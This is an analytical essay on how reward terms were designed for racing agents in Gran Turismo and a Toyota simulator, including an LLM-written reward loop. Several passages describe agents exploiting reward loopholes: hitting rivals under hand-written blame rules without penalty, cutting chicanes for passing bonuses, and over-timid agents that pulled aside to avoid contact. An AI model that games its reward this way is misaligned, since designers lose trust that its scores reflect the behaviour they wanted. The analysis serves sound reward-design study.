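A simulator outside a commercial game may have no built-in system for judging when a car has left the track. *Towards an Autonomous Test Driver* (Subosits, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that the Toyota Research Institute trained to stand in for a professional test driver, so that engineers could try out changes to a racing car in simulation. For the Fuji Speedway, the researchers started with a rule that all four tyres must stay inside the white lines, then widened the limits wherever a professional driver's recorded laps had gone beyond them.

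The widened limit was meant to make the comparison fair. If the professional uses a metre of kerb at some corner and the agent may not, the agent's lap time is a poorer measure of its driving. But the limit depends on what one driver did. If the driver ran wide by mistake on one lap, the agent is allowed to use that space on every lap, and to combine the widest moments of all the recorded laps in a single one. By contrast, the game's ruling, used for GT Sophy, applies equally to everyone, but the designers have to accept whatever the game allows.

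The rewards are close relatives. The test driver also earns metres of progress only while it is on the racing surface, and it pays a penalty with the square of its speed when it leaves:

penalty = q × e × v²

where v is the speed, q is the weight, and e is the car's position across the track, with 1 at the left edge and −1 at the right. The penalty applies only beyond the edges. Taken literally, the formula changes sign on the right-hand side, so the code presumably uses the size of e and ignores its sign.

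The team set both q and the weight on progress to 1, which makes the penalty very large if speed is in metres per second. At 50 m/s, one step just past the edge loses 2,500 points, while a step on the road earns 5, so a single step off the track cancels the reward from 50 seconds of driving. In the invented chicane, the penalty weight would be more than a thousand times the break-even value. No shortcut would earn nearly enough progress to offset the penalty, so the agent has no incentive to consider one.

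The heavy penalty for leaving the track could have taught the car to stay parked, but it shrinks to nothing at low speed, and the team also ended an episode, with a further penalty, if the car stopped or went too far off the track. Each episode started at a random point on the circuit with the car already moving at half its racing speed. The trained agents scored about 6,900 points on average, with a standard deviation of only 7 across four training runs. They must have left the track at racing speed very rarely, since one step off the track at that speed would have removed a third of the total.

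The agent beat the professional's best lap with all four versions of the car tested. In the normal set-up, its lap took 96.63 seconds and the professional's took 98.38. In the second half of the lap it drove closer to the inside edge than the professional did, which shortened its path but lowered its minimum speed in the corners.

This line was legal but not the best available. When the team added a penalty for straying from the professional's average path, the agent's average lap over the four versions of the car fell from 96.69 to 96.42 seconds. The more restricted agent was also faster at Maggiore. Restricting how an agent drives can't make the fastest possible lap any faster, but it can help training find a faster lap than it otherwise would.

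## GT Sophy and other cars: turning the stewards' rules into numbers

A progress reward depends on how fast a car advances, not on its place in the race. When Wurman and colleagues trained GT Sophy among other cars with this reward, the agent learned to follow the car ahead if that car was fast enough, because following earned a large reward without the risk of a crash.

In an invented example, the agent could drive 1% faster than the car ahead, which is doing 50 m/s. At GT Sophy's discount factor, continuing at 50 m/s is worth about 481 m of progress, so passing adds only about 4.8 m. If trying to pass carries a 5% risk of an accident that loses the agent 200 m, the expected loss is 10 m, and the agent does better by staying behind.

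### The passing bonus

The designers took their remedy from Song and colleagues, who had rewarded their agent for the ground it gained on each nearby car. For each opponent, GT Sophy's version is

bonus = L(before) − L(after)

where L is the distance along the centreline from the agent to the opponent, positive when the opponent is ahead. A step counts if the opponent was at most 40 m ahead or 20 m behind, either when the step began or when it ended. Closing from 12 m to 11 m earns 1, and so does stretching a lead from 5 m to 6 m. A complete pass, from 40 m behind to 20 m in front, earns 60 before weighting.

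In the invented example, each metre gained on the car ahead now counts 1 + w times, where w is the weight of the bonus relative to progress. Trying to pass is the better choice when w exceeds about 1.1.

The agent earns a bonus for gaining ground on an opponent and loses as much when the opponent gains ground on it, so it can't profit by letting an opponent pass and then passing it again. The loss also gives the agent a reason to defend its position.

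Song and colleagues' formula could in principle be exploited at the edge of its range, because it counts a step only if the opponent is in range when the step ends. With a range of 40 m, a car would earn 2 for closing from 41 m to 39 m and lose nothing for dropping back to 41 m, so it could repeat this and collect 2 each time. GT Sophy's version counts both steps, so they cancel. Song and colleagues don't report an agent that exploited the formula this way.

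Wurman and colleagues tested the passing bonus in races at Sarthe between two teams of four cars. The eight finishers score 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, so teams that tie score 19.5 each and a team that takes the last four places scores 10. Against a slightly weakened GT Sophy, agents trained with the full method averaged 19.73 points and agents trained without the passing bonus averaged 14.88, the largest drop from any change in the comparison. Removing the special practice in slipstreaming, in which a car follows another closely to reduce its air resistance before passing, lowered the average to 18.57.

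### A new reason to cut chicanes

The mask applied to off-course progress but not to the passing bonus, so a car could still earn the bonus by crossing the grass. If one car cuts across the invented chicane at 70 m/s while a rival follows its 120 m of road at 30 m/s, the rival has covered only 43 m when the first car rejoins the road, so the first car gains 77 m.

The bonus applies to every rival in range, so with cars 10, 25 and 40 m ahead, the cut would earn 30, 45 and 60, or 135 in total before weighting. For a car on its own, the same cut was worth only 60 m after masking, so an off-course penalty large enough to deter a lone car may be too small in traffic.

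Wurman and colleagues therefore set the passing bonus to zero in the first and final chicanes at Sarthe. This also removes the reward for a clean pass there and makes the bonus slightly asymmetric again. A car could fall behind in the chicane without a passing penalty, then earn the bonus for passing on the straight that follows. The gain would be tiny, because a car reaches each chicane only once in a lap of more than three minutes and loses progress by falling behind.

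### Contact without blame

The agent can tell from the game when it touches another car, but not who caused the contact or whether it deserves a penalty. In top-level races, human stewards decide both. Small accidental touches are common and acceptable. For anything worse, the rules are ambiguous and the stewards consider the context, including what the contact did to the cars involved. Alisa Devlic, a Sony AI researcher, recalls that the team had neither precise rules nor a dataset to learn from.

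A driver can also be penalized because of someone else's mistake. Suppose a human brakes for a corner 0.3 seconds before the agent expects, and both cars slow at 10 m/s². The human's car stays 3 m/s slower, so a 5 m gap closes in about 1.8 seconds. The agent then hits the car in front, and stewards will usually blame the agent. In chess and Go, one player's weak move never brings a penalty on the other.

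### A penalty for every contact

Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes early tests in which the designers penalised agents for any contact, whoever caused it. Against some of the best drivers at Polyphony Digital, these agents were sometimes too cautious, braking near other cars and giving way when one approached. Opponents could have learned to exploit this.

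To show the effect more clearly, the team trained an agent with very large collision penalties. The agent pulled over to the side of the road, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove alone.

An agent can avoid contact simply by waiting. At 50 m/s, a five-second wait reduces its discounted progress by 41%, or about 196 m. If it has an even chance of touching another car in the pack, waiting is better once the total penalty for a contact exceeds roughly 390 m of progress, ignoring the passing bonus. If a more skilled agent has a one-in-twenty chance, the penalty would have to exceed about 3,900 m. A penalty that makes a clumsy agent wait can therefore be too small to keep a skilled one out of the pack.

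### Rules that assign blame

The team next tried to penalise the agent only for collisions it caused. It considered training a classifier on labelled collisions to identify which car was to blame, but it had too few examples. Instead, it wrote rules by hand, based on those examples and conversations with stewards.

Sony AI reports that under every version of these rules, the agent found a way to hit an opponent without being penalised. Wurman and colleagues write that as they tried to make the rules model blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers found the agents much too aggressive.

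Sony AI doesn't list the loopholes, but a hypothetical rule shows how one could arise. If a rule assigns fault only to the car behind, an agent can draw level with a rival and push it off the road without being penalised. The rule may match the stewards' decisions in nearly every collision that human drivers cause, but the agent's training favours the collisions where the two differ.

Just over a week before the July 2021 races, the team ran an internal test against strong drivers at Polyphony Digital. The agents crashed into opponents to push them out of the way and blocked aggressively when someone tried to pass. The drivers said the stewards would throw such agents out of the real event. Jalopnik's *Sony Trained An AI To Be So Good At Gran Turismo* describes a clip in which GT Sophy brakes far too late for the first chicane at Dragon Trail and knocks two rivals aside.

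In the remaining week, the team changed the reward, trained a new batch of agents and tested them. Training an agent to drive in traffic took 7 to 12 days on 21 consoles, so they probably had time for only one round, even with several agents learning in parallel.

### The three final penalties

The reward developed that week adds a small penalty for any contact to larger penalties for the worst kinds, each with its own weight.

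- **Any-collision penalty:** −1 at each step in which the agent touches another car.
- **Rear-end penalty:** −‖v − vᵢ‖² for each car i that the agent touches and that is ahead of it, where v and vᵢ are the two cars' velocities.
- **Unsporting-collision penalty, at Sarthe only:** −1 if the agent hits a car from behind or sideswipes it on a straight, or if it touches a car in a bend, unless that car ran into the back of the agent.

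Wurman and colleagues added the unsporting-collision penalty because Sarthe's speed and difficulty made it hard for agents to avoid contact, and raising the any-collision penalty made them very timid. The table gives the values of the three terms for some typical contacts, per step and before weighting, assuming speeds in metres per second.

| Contact | Any-collision | Rear-end | Unsporting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
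| Agent hits the car ahead on a straight, going 5 m/s faster | −1 | −25 | −1 |
| Agent matches the speed of the car ahead on a straight and pushes it | −1 | About 0 | −1 |
| Agent, slightly ahead, swerves into a car beside it on a straight | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Cars touch side by side in a bend, with the agent slightly ahead | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Another car runs into the back of the agent | −1 | 0 | 0 |

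The rear-end penalty depends on the difference in speed between the cars. Song and colleagues had used the square of the agent's own speed, as in their wall penalty, which penalizes a light touch as much as a heavy impact at the same speed. The newer formula fits the harm better, but it gives almost no penalty when an agent matches a rival's speed and pushes it along. On Seaside and Maggiore, only the any-collision penalty discourages this.

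The last row of the table shows another loophole. If the agent brakes sharply in front of a rival and the rival runs into it, neither of the more selective terms would penalize the agent. The any-collision penalty would still reduce its reward for provoking the crash.

The any-collision penalty closed the loopholes because it applies to every contact. When a more precise rule wrongly exempts a contact, the agent can shove rivals without penalty and gain progress and passing bonuses by doing so. But the any-collision penalty also penalizes the agent for other drivers' errors, which gives it a reason to keep its distance. A small weight keeps that reason weak, and the two selective terms can punish clear misconduct heavily without making the agent avoid traffic. Because the weight is small, though, a brief touch that wins a place could still gain the agent more reward than it loses.

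### Why the penalty no longer made the agent timid

The any-collision penalty had made the agent timid in the first tests. The designers credit two other improvements for the agent not being timid later. It had become better at driving near other cars, and it was training against better opponents.

Part of the agent's skill came from how the program described other cars to its neural network. The team first tried up to two dozen virtual rays that measured the distance to the nearest car in each direction. But a car between two rays could go undetected, and the agent couldn't tell from distance alone whether another car was braking. The team then divided the area around the agent into a grid and gave the network the speed and position of the nearest car in each cell. This left out any second car in the same cell, and the agent's reaction could change abruptly when a car crossed a cell boundary.

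The final version used two lists, one of cars ahead and one of cars behind, ordered by race position. Each list held up to seven cars, within 60 m ahead (75 m at Sarthe) or 20 m behind. Larger networks, a better learning algorithm and practice in selected race situations also helped.

Sony AI illustrates the result with a moment from the October races in which GT Sophy runs side by side with a rival on a straight. When GT Sophy's car is moved closer to the rival in the illustration, the agent still prefers to drive straight on, but the reward it expects from steering into the rival drops steeply. It had learned to avoid contact without avoiding closeness, which the timid agents had not.

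The choice of opponents mattered because an agent that races only copies of itself never meets a driver who brakes early. GT Sophy trained against the game's built-in drivers and agents from earlier experiments that the team had picked by hand for good behaviour. In some exercises, simple controllers kept an opponent on one side of a straight so the agent would learn to pass on either side.

### Removing the penalties and changing the opponents

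Wurman and colleagues tested the collision penalties in seven-lap races at Sarthe, with four newly trained agents against four copies of the GT Sophy version that raced in October. They recorded the team score and a rough count of "questionable collisions", contacts that might have brought a penalty, and averaged each over ten races.

Removing the any-collision penalty made the agents notably more aggressive, and so did removing all the collision penalties. Test drivers and stewards judged both groups much too unsportsmanlike. This is good evidence that the other two penalties weren't enough on their own, even after the agents' skill and opponents had improved.

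For the effect of opponents, the team trained five agents from scratch against each of three groups.

| Training opponents | Result against the October GT Sophy |
| --- | --- |
| Built-in drivers only | Middling scores and many questionable collisions |
| Earlier agents prone to causing accidents | Weak scores, because the agents avoided other cars |
| Built-in drivers and well-behaved earlier agents | Best on both scores and collisions |

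Sony AI describes the agents in the middle row as having a kind of "learned helplessness". They had learned that a car nearby usually meant a collision, so keeping away was the best response. The collision penalties produced timid or competitive driving depending on the agent's practice opponents, so a penalty weight tuned with one set of opponents may be wrong for another.

The chart of the penalty tests runs up to 120 questionable collisions and the chart of the opponent tests only up to 50, which suggests that removing penalties did more harm than choosing poor opponents. The comparison is weakened by the choice of rivals, which were all copies of the October agent. That agent had trained against the mixed group, so the mixed-group agents faced the most familiar driving. None of these figures come from races against people.

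### The races of 2021

GT Sophy raced four of the best human players in Japan on 2 July and 21 October 2021, with four cars on each side. The Sarthe race counted double. The table gives the points for each race, calculated from the finishing positions in Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022), and the stewards' decisions on contact.

| | July | October |
| --- | --- | --- |
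| Seaside and Maggiore, GT Sophy–humans | 40–38 | 54–24 |
| Sarthe, GT Sophy–humans | 30–48 | 50–28 |
| Total, GT Sophy–humans | 70–86 | 104–52 |
| Contact decisions against GT Sophy | 2 infractions, 1 warning | 2 penalties at Sarthe |
| Contact decisions against the humans | 1 infraction | 1 penalty, 2 warnings at Sarthe |

The stewards faulted GT Sophy for contact about as often in October as in July. The counts are too small to show whether its racing etiquette improved, but Takuma Miyazono, one of its opponents, thought it had. In the *MIT Technology Review* article *Sony’s racing AI destroyed its human competitors by being nice (and fast)*, he recalls that in July the agent took corners so aggressively that it pushed human drivers off the track, while in October it left just enough room for a car beside it.

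The article gives penalties as a key reason for the July defeat, but the team's own analysis offers more specific evidence for a different cause. At Sarthe, GT Sophy had qualified nearly 1.5 seconds faster than the humans, yet it took until the last lap to close a gap of about one second. One of its cars then drove the fastest lap of the race while alone after a spin, which suggested that the others were hesitating because of cars ahead.

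The training data confirmed this. The agent had rarely practised with an opponent 30 to 75 m ahead, and it relied too much on an input that reported only whether there was a car within 75 m, so it slowed down as if every such car were close. On the last lap, another GT Sophy passed Tomoaki Yamanaka for second place, then braked when he attacked and let him back through. Its training opponents had been too slow to catch up once the agent was ahead, so it had little experience of being passed.

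The July agent was too aggressive in some situations and too timid in others. A heavier collision penalty would probably have made it more hesitant, and a lighter one would have encouraged more shoving. In the 111 days before the rematch, the team removed the misleading input, added practice with opponents 30 to 70 m ahead, and trained against faster, well-behaved agents. It also replaced July's two policies, one for driving alone and one for traffic, with a single network, because a car had spun when it switched policies in the middle of a corner. Wurman and colleagues mention small changes to the rewards, but most of the changes they describe were to what the agent saw and practised.

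The start at Sarthe remained a problem. The cars start from a standstill close to the first chicane. Eight GT Sophys could get through it fairly smoothly, but agents and humans racing together always bumped. The team tried many versions of the reward to find a policy for the start that its test drivers accepted and that didn't lose too many places. In October, GT Sophy used this policy for the first 2,100 m and a slightly more competitive one after that. Even so, the leading GT Sophy collided with a human driver in the first chicane, slid off and fell to last place before recovering to win. In a friendly race right afterwards, the starting policy drove the whole distance with similar results, so it doesn't seem to have been much slower than the more competitive one.

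### Choosing which agent to race

Training doesn't end with one finished agent. GT Sophy's behaviour continued to vary after its average performance had stopped improving, and one saved version might be slightly better at slipstreaming while the next was worse in the chicane. The team saved policies at regular intervals and ended up with thousands. Wurman and colleagues describe how they chose among them:

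1. Each policy raced other agents, and the team kept those with the best trade-offs between lap time and the figures for collisions and leaving the track.
2. The survivors took a set of tests on lap speed, starts, slipstreaming and other skills. A committee studied the rankings, plots and videos and picked those that seemed most competitive and best behaved.
3. These policies raced one another in a tournament, which the team scored on points and collisions.
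4. The finalists raced against test drivers at Polyphony Digital, whose impressions counted towards the final choice.

After July, the team added tests for whether a policy slowed down unnecessarily behind a distant car or braked when a rival attacked, and used them to discard timid policies. Selection therefore corrected some of the same faults as the new training.

A referee in the *Peer Review File* called this selection "quite crucial" to the system's success and wanted it described in the main text. Another objected that human expertise seemed to have shaped everything, from the rewards and opponents to the choice of the final policy. The designers replied that the last policy trained was usually not the best, and that human judgement was necessary because sportsmanship has no precise definition. Elia Kaufmann, a co-author of Song and colleagues' paper, says in the *MIT Technology Review*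 article that people still decide which of the behaviours GT Sophy learns count as good etiquette.

Choosing from so many policies can hide a poorly designed reward. If only one policy in 500 behaves well, a team that saves 5,000 will still have about ten good ones to choose from. GT Sophy's conduct in the October races is therefore weak evidence of how a typical policy from the same training would behave.

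The tests at Sarthe are more informative because the agents trained with the mixed opponents were the last policies of their runs, not hand-picked ones. They still did better on both score and collisions than the agents trained with other opponents, so selection can't explain the difference. Unsportsmanlike driving appeared without the any-collision penalty, which suggests that the reward was the main restraint on deliberate contact. Selection probably mattered more for the finer balance between giving way and holding a line, where policies from the same run differed and the designers had no formula for what they wanted.

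It is hard to measure how much each contributed, partly because the October races used only selected policies. Racing an unselected policy against the same drivers would have shown how much the committee added, but the team doesn't report such a race. Even that comparison would still involve some human selection, because the agents learned racing etiquette against opponents that the team had chosen for good behaviour.

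## Gran Turismo 7: the same penalties in camera-driven agents and in the released game

GT Sophy drove with information that no human driver has, including the exact shape of the road for the next six seconds and the speed and position of nearby cars. After 2022, researchers at Sony AI trained agents in Gran Turismo 7 that steer by a camera image instead, and rewrote several of the penalty terms.

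### Driving alone by camera

Vasco, Seno and colleagues trained the earlier of these agents in *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo*. It receives a 64-by-64-pixel view of the road ten times a second, along with 17 numbers that a real car could measure on board, such as its speed, acceleration and recent steering. During training, the critics receive the shape of the road ahead instead of the image. The finished agent doesn't use the critics, so it drives without a map.

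The agent drove three time trials that Gran Turismo 7 had held as online events, with the same cars and tyres as the players.

| Circuit | Car | Human players | Agent's laps faster than the best human lap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monza | Ferrari 330 P4 | 138,306 | 94.0% |
| Tokyo Expressway | Nismo 400R | 131,598 | 99.8% |
| Spa | Alfa Romeo 4C | 144,308 | 100% |

Each percentage covers 500 laps, 100 from the fastest policy of each of five training runs. The reward was

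r = progress − 10 t₁v − 10 t₂v − 3|Δθ| − 5h

where t₁ is the time in the last step that three or more tyres spent outside the track, t₂ is the time the car spent touching a wall, v is its speed and Δθ is the change in steering angle in radians. The last term, h, runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the agent swings the wheel one way and straight back.

For each metre the car drives off course, the penalty takes away 10 m of progress if v is in metres per second, or 36 m if it is in km/h. In the invented chicane, a car that cuts across 100 m of grass at 252 km/h gains 180 m if nothing masks its progress. A penalty weight of 1.8 would cancel that gain, and the agent's weight is more than five times as large. Vasco and colleagues describe no mask, and with a weight this large they would hardly need one.

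The weights can't be compared directly with the 2022 weights, which mostly multiplied the square of the speed and differed from circuit to circuit. The camera agent uses one set of weights for all three circuits. A penalty linear in speed probably makes that easier because it varies less. The penalty for a second on the grass is six times as large at 300 km/h as at 50 km/h, instead of 36 times. GT Sophy's training at Sarthe had already used the linear form to avoid very large penalties.

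The change also affects slow cars. The table shows the net reward per step for a car touching a wall, assuming speed is in metres per second and contact lasts the whole step. Fuchs and colleagues used the first penalty in 2020, and the last column uses the doubled wall weight of the 2025 agent described below.

| Speed along the wall | 2020: 0.0005 × speed squared | 2024: weight 10, linear | 2025: weight 20, linear |
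| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 m/s | 0.49 | −4.5 | −9.5 |
| 20 m/s | 1.8 | −18 | −38 |
| 50 m/s | 3.75 | −45 | −95 |

Leaning on a wall now loses reward at any speed, so the agent no longer has an incentive to grind along it. But an agent stuck against a wall early in training does better by stopping, which is how some of the 2020 agents learned to stand still under a heavy fixed penalty. The camera agent did not learn to stand still. One likely reason is that its training runs began at random places on the track, at speeds of up to 105 km/h, so it often earned reward for progress before it hit a wall. Some runs began just off the road, which would have taught it to rejoin.

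As at Sarthe, the linear penalty gives a car that has left the road less reason to slow down than the squared penalty did.

### Penalties for steering

The agent can change its steering angle by at most 3 degrees per step. At a weight of 3, it loses 0.16 points for the largest change, or about 3% of the progress a car makes in a step at 180 km/h, so the penalty only mildly encourages smooth steering.

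The history penalty is much stronger. It applies when two successive steering changes are in opposite directions and both exceed 0.8 degrees. The value of h is about 0.25 at that threshold, about 0.5 when the two changes add up to 2 degrees, and nearly 1 when they add up to 4. An agent that alternates 2-degree steering changes left and right loses about 5 points per step, which cancels its entire progress reward at 180 km/h.

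No racing rule forbids steering rapidly back and forth, but Vasco and colleagues wanted to discourage large jumps and inconsistent decisions. Their two steering penalties replace GT Sophy's tyre-slip penalty. Like that penalty, they are rewards for how to drive, a kind Knox and colleagues warn about. They could discourage the quick correction a driver needs to catch a slide, though a few steps penalised at 5 points each lose far less reward than a spin. The published ablations change the agent's inputs and training but keep every reward term, so the effect of these two penalties on lap time is unknown.

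### Racing 19 cars by camera

Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025), in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo*, extended the camera agent to racing against other cars. They gave it a memory because a car alongside or behind is often out of view. The agent started last of 20 cars and raced the game's built-in drivers over four laps. Its reward combined the terms above with three from GT Sophy.

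| Term | GT Sophy, 2022 | Camera agent alone, 2024 | Camera agent in races, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Progress | Masked off course | 1 | 1 |
| Off course, three or more tyres | Squared, but linear at Sarthe | 10, linear | 10, linear |
| Wall contact | Squared | 10, linear | 20, linear |
| Tyre slip | On two of three circuits | None | None |
| Steering change | None | 3 | 0.5 |
| Steering history | None | 5 | 5 |
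| Passing | Yes | None | 3 |
| Any contact with a car | Yes | None | 6 |
| Squared speed difference in a contact | Only with a car ahead | None | 0.5 |

The speed-difference penalty no longer depends on which car was ahead, so, as Lee and colleagues describe it, the agent loses reward even when another car hits it from behind. This avoids the loopholes that appeared when GT Sophy's designers tried to assign blame, but it also penalises the agent for other drivers' mistakes.

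An agent that pushes another car at matched speed loses only the fixed 6 points per step. A complete pass, from 40 m behind to 20 m in front, earns 180 points, as much as the agent loses in three seconds of pushing. If half a second of contact lets it pass a car it would otherwise stay behind, it still gains a net 150 points.

The passing formula, as printed, has the same weakness at the edge of its range as Song and colleagues' formula. The amounts involved are tiny compared with the 180 points for a pass, and Lee and colleagues do not report any agent exploiting it.

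Lee and colleagues measured the winning margin (the distance to the best-placed opponent at the finish) and the total time in contact with other cars. In Tokyo, the agent had a larger winning margin than a retrained GT Sophy, a human expert and Mikail Hizal, a former Gran Turismo champion. At Spa, its margin matched GT Sophy's and was larger than both people's. At Sarthe, its margin was larger than the expert's and most of Hizal's, but it spent longer in contact with other cars than Hizal did. GT Sophy also had less contact there, which they attribute to its access to the other cars' exact positions at the crowded first corner.

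From each training run, the researchers chose the policy with the largest winning margin among those with less contact time than Hizal's worst race. The chosen policy could therefore still touch other cars more than Hizal usually did.

### Three tyres or one

Both camera agents count a car as off course once three tyres are out, as GT Sophy did in 2022. The GT Sophy version that Ma and colleagues used as a baseline in late 2025 has a stricter penalty, based on the longest time any one tyre spent off course since the last step. They also told a language model that the game's designers consider a car out of bounds when any of its four tyres is off the racing area. The camera agents and this baseline all drove in Gran Turismo 7, so a change of game doesn't explain the difference.

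An invented corner shows the effect of the definition. A road 10 m wide turns through a right angle, with a centreline radius of 50 m. The track limit is the white line, with a kerb beyond it on the inside. A car 1.8 m wide can drive an arc with a radius of about 74 m if it keeps every tyre inside the line, or about 76 m if it puts its two inside tyres up to a metre onto the kerb. At around 34 m/s, the larger arc saves just under a tenth of a second, or about 3 m of progress.

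Under the three-tyre rule, the kerb line is legal and the agent gains the 3 m. Under the one-tyre rule, the inside tyres are out for about 30 m. Even a penalty of 1 point per metre would deduct 30 points for a gain of 3, so a well-trained agent would stay off the kerb. If the game treats the kerb as part of the racing area, the two rules differ in the same way at the kerb's outer edge instead.

Ten such corners would save nearly a second a lap, about four times GT Sophy's winning margin at Lago Maggiore in 2021, so lap times under the two definitions are not comparable. If the online time trials held human players to the one-tyre rule, the camera agent had more room than they did. Vasco and colleagues don't discuss this, but the events may well have used the three-tyre rule.

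### Fast laps without an infringement count

Vasco and colleagues' 2024 results are lap times, and they do not report how many laps went off course or touched a wall. In one chicane at Monza, the agent drove closer to the track limits than the fastest human and lost only 16.5% as much speed, which gained it 0.24 seconds. In Tokyo it also drove much closer to the kerb than the fastest human. The heavy penalties make serious cheating unlikely, but neither the lap times nor the driving lines show how often the car crossed the track limits.

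Lee and colleagues count contact with other cars but not with walls, and they report no figures for driving off course. A wall count would have been most useful in Tokyo, where the track has almost no run-off and the agent had its clearest advantage. At Spa, they credit the agent with exploiting the kerbs.

A later time-trial result is harder to interpret. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) fitted reward weights to ranked examples of driving. For fast driving, they ranked the built-in drivers' laps by time and fitted only the progress weight, which rose from 1 to about 7. An agent trained with that weight averaged 270.7 seconds per lap of Sarthe across 552 cars, compared with 276.0 for the default reward. A different fitting method lowered the weight to 0.5, and that agent averaged 277.7 seconds.

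Every other weight stayed fixed, so multiplying the progress weight by seven made the penalties a seventh as large relative to progress. Sony AI had shown an agent cutting corners at Sarthe to lap faster, so some of the 5.3 seconds may come from shortcuts. Larger rewards also reduce the relative size of the training algorithm's bonus for varied choices, which could make the driving more precise. Muslimani and colleagues count unfinished laps in this test but not trips off the track, so their figures can't separate the two explanations.

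### An opponent for ordinary players

Players could first race GT Sophy in Gran Turismo 7 in February 2023, on four circuits. Sony AI's *From Research to Deployment in One Year* (2023) describes that release as limited to one month. According to Sony AI's 2026 retrospective, a permanent version followed in November 2023, with more than 340 cars on nine tracks. Version 2.1, released in March 2025, let players choose and tune the agent's car and set its tyre and fuel consumption. Version 3.0 followed in December 2025 as part of a paid add-on.

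By version 2.1, the goal had changed to what Peter Wurman, who led the GT Sophy research, describes as an achievable, fun race for both beginners and advanced players. Beating a beginner by a minute doesn't serve that goal. Beginners also brake early and wander across the road, which makes contact more likely. Nobody reviews a replay after a race at home, so how fairly the agent drives depends on its training and on any penalties the game applies.

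Sony AI reports training version 2.1 for more "sportsmanship, finesse, and temperament" and working with Polyphony Digital on the balance, but doesn't specify which reward terms or weights it changed. The best evidence of those changes is the baseline listed by Ma and colleagues, who present it as the current reward, refined over time with game designers. Unlike the 2022 reward, it includes the two steering penalties and the one-tyre rule, and it omits the tyre-slip and unsporting-collision terms. It still has a constant penalty for any contact and another based on an estimate of who was at fault. Ma and colleagues trained the baseline for one car on one track, so the released versions may differ.

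The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes GT Sophy as a learned opponent in Gran Turismo 7, which supplies the tracks, cars, physics and rules. Polyphony Digital could therefore change how the game punishes a shortcut without retraining the agent, which would keep driving as it had learned to under its old reward.

### Manners as a setting

A single penalty weight has to suit every player, but some want tougher opponents than others. *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Gran Turismo 7 agent with settings for overtaking, defending, saving tyres, saving fuel and aggressiveness, which a user can change while it drives. These settings are part of the agent's input, and each run during training draws new values for them, so one network learns the whole range.

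The aggressiveness control sets the size of a penalty region around each opponent. GT Sophy's collision penalties applied only on contact, and it learned to race very close to other cars without touching them. A penalty region discourages driving close to other cars, so a large one should produce an agent that leaves plenty of room and that opponents can perhaps bully.

Capobianco and colleagues' main racing results concern tyres and fuel. When driving most carefully, the agent could go up to 60% longer before a pit stop but lost two to three seconds a lap. When they reversed the sign of the tyre-wear penalty, it learned to drift, deliberately sliding its rear wheels through corners. GTPlanet's *Gran Turismo Sophy Learns Tire Management and Fuel Consumption* describes an experimental version, shown at the Gran Turismo World Series finals in Amsterdam, that let players manage the agent's behaviour.

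Muslimani and colleagues measured how changing the reward weights affects how aggressively agents race. They asked experts to rank race videos from most aggressive to most timid, then fitted the passing and collision weights to those rankings. Both weights were 0.5 by default. The fitted aggressive reward had a passing weight of about 2.7 and almost no collision penalty, while the timid one had no passing reward and a collision weight of about 2.4.

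In three-lap races at Sarthe against 19 built-in drivers, the aggressive agents hit other cars and left the track significantly more often than agents with the default reward, but they did not finish significantly higher. The timid agents hit other cars and left the track less often than the default agents, but finished lower.

The aggressive agents also show how a passing bonus can weaken a track-limit penalty. The other fitting method produced an aggressive reward with a lower passing weight of 1.4 and, again, almost no collision penalty. Both aggressive rewards had the same off-course penalty, but the agents with the higher passing weight left the track significantly more often. This fits the risk that GT Sophy's designers guarded against by switching off the passing bonus in two chicanes at Sarthe.

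The count includes every time even one tyre left the track, so some of the extra excursions may have been harmless, and others may have followed collisions. Muslimani and colleagues also picked the most aggressive policies for testing. Even so, a designer who raises the passing reward to make an opponent livelier should probably raise the off-course penalty too.

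## Gran Turismo 7, 2025: rewards written by a language model

People wrote the terms of all the rewards described so far, often after watching an agent exploit an earlier version. Ma and colleagues instead used a language model to write the reward terms. They wanted a Gran Turismo 7 agent that could match GT Sophy, and the goal they gave the model was to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". They kept the goal vague to avoid imposing their own idea of good racing.

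### One round of the loop

A run has four rounds, and each round has the same steps:

1. OpenAI's gpt-4o reads the goal and a commented list of the quantities the game reports. It describes a set of reward terms in English, then writes each one as a short Python function and gives it a weight. If the code crashes on random test data, the model gets the error message and tries again. It writes ten rewards this way.
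2. A filter keeps the five rewards that agree best with the choices the judge made in earlier rounds.
3. Five agents train from scratch, one on each reward, for 300 epochs of 6,000 training steps.
4. The judge, gpt-4.1, which can read images as well as text, picks the better driver in each of the ten possible pairs. A statistical model turns these choices into a ranking.
5. One of the researchers watches the top-ranked agent and writes feedback.
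6. The next round starts from that agent's reward code, the feedback, and a record of how much each term earned during training. The language model can change a weight, rewrite a term, remove one or add one.

After the fourth round, new agents train with the winning reward for 1,500 epochs, about as long as the GT Sophy baseline. That baseline takes about ten days on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStations, so a 300-epoch agent should take about two days. The 20 short training runs add up to four full-length runs.

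The judge compares only agents from the same round, so if all five agents in round four drive worse than the winner of round three, the loop still returns one of them unless the person steps in. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) avoids this in a similar system for simulated walking robots. It keeps every past reward with a record of how the robot moved, so the search can go back to an earlier attempt when a change makes things worse.

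### A filter with too little data

Training is expensive, so Ma and colleagues wanted to discard bad rewards before training on them. Their filter takes pairs of recorded drives for which the judge has already picked a winner. For each drive, it calculates the average reward per step under the new reward function. The function agrees with the judge if it gives the winner the higher average. The score, called the trajectory alignment coefficient, is

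σ = (2P − D)/D

where D is the number of pairs and P is the number on which the two agree. A reward that agrees on eight pairs out of ten scores 0.6, and one that assigns numbers at random scores about 0.

In the first round there are no pairs, so the filter can't distinguish between the ten rewards. By the fourth round it has 30 pairs. Ma and colleagues found that the score predicted which agents the judge would prefer only after about 100 pairs, and they concede that the filter probably did little for their results.

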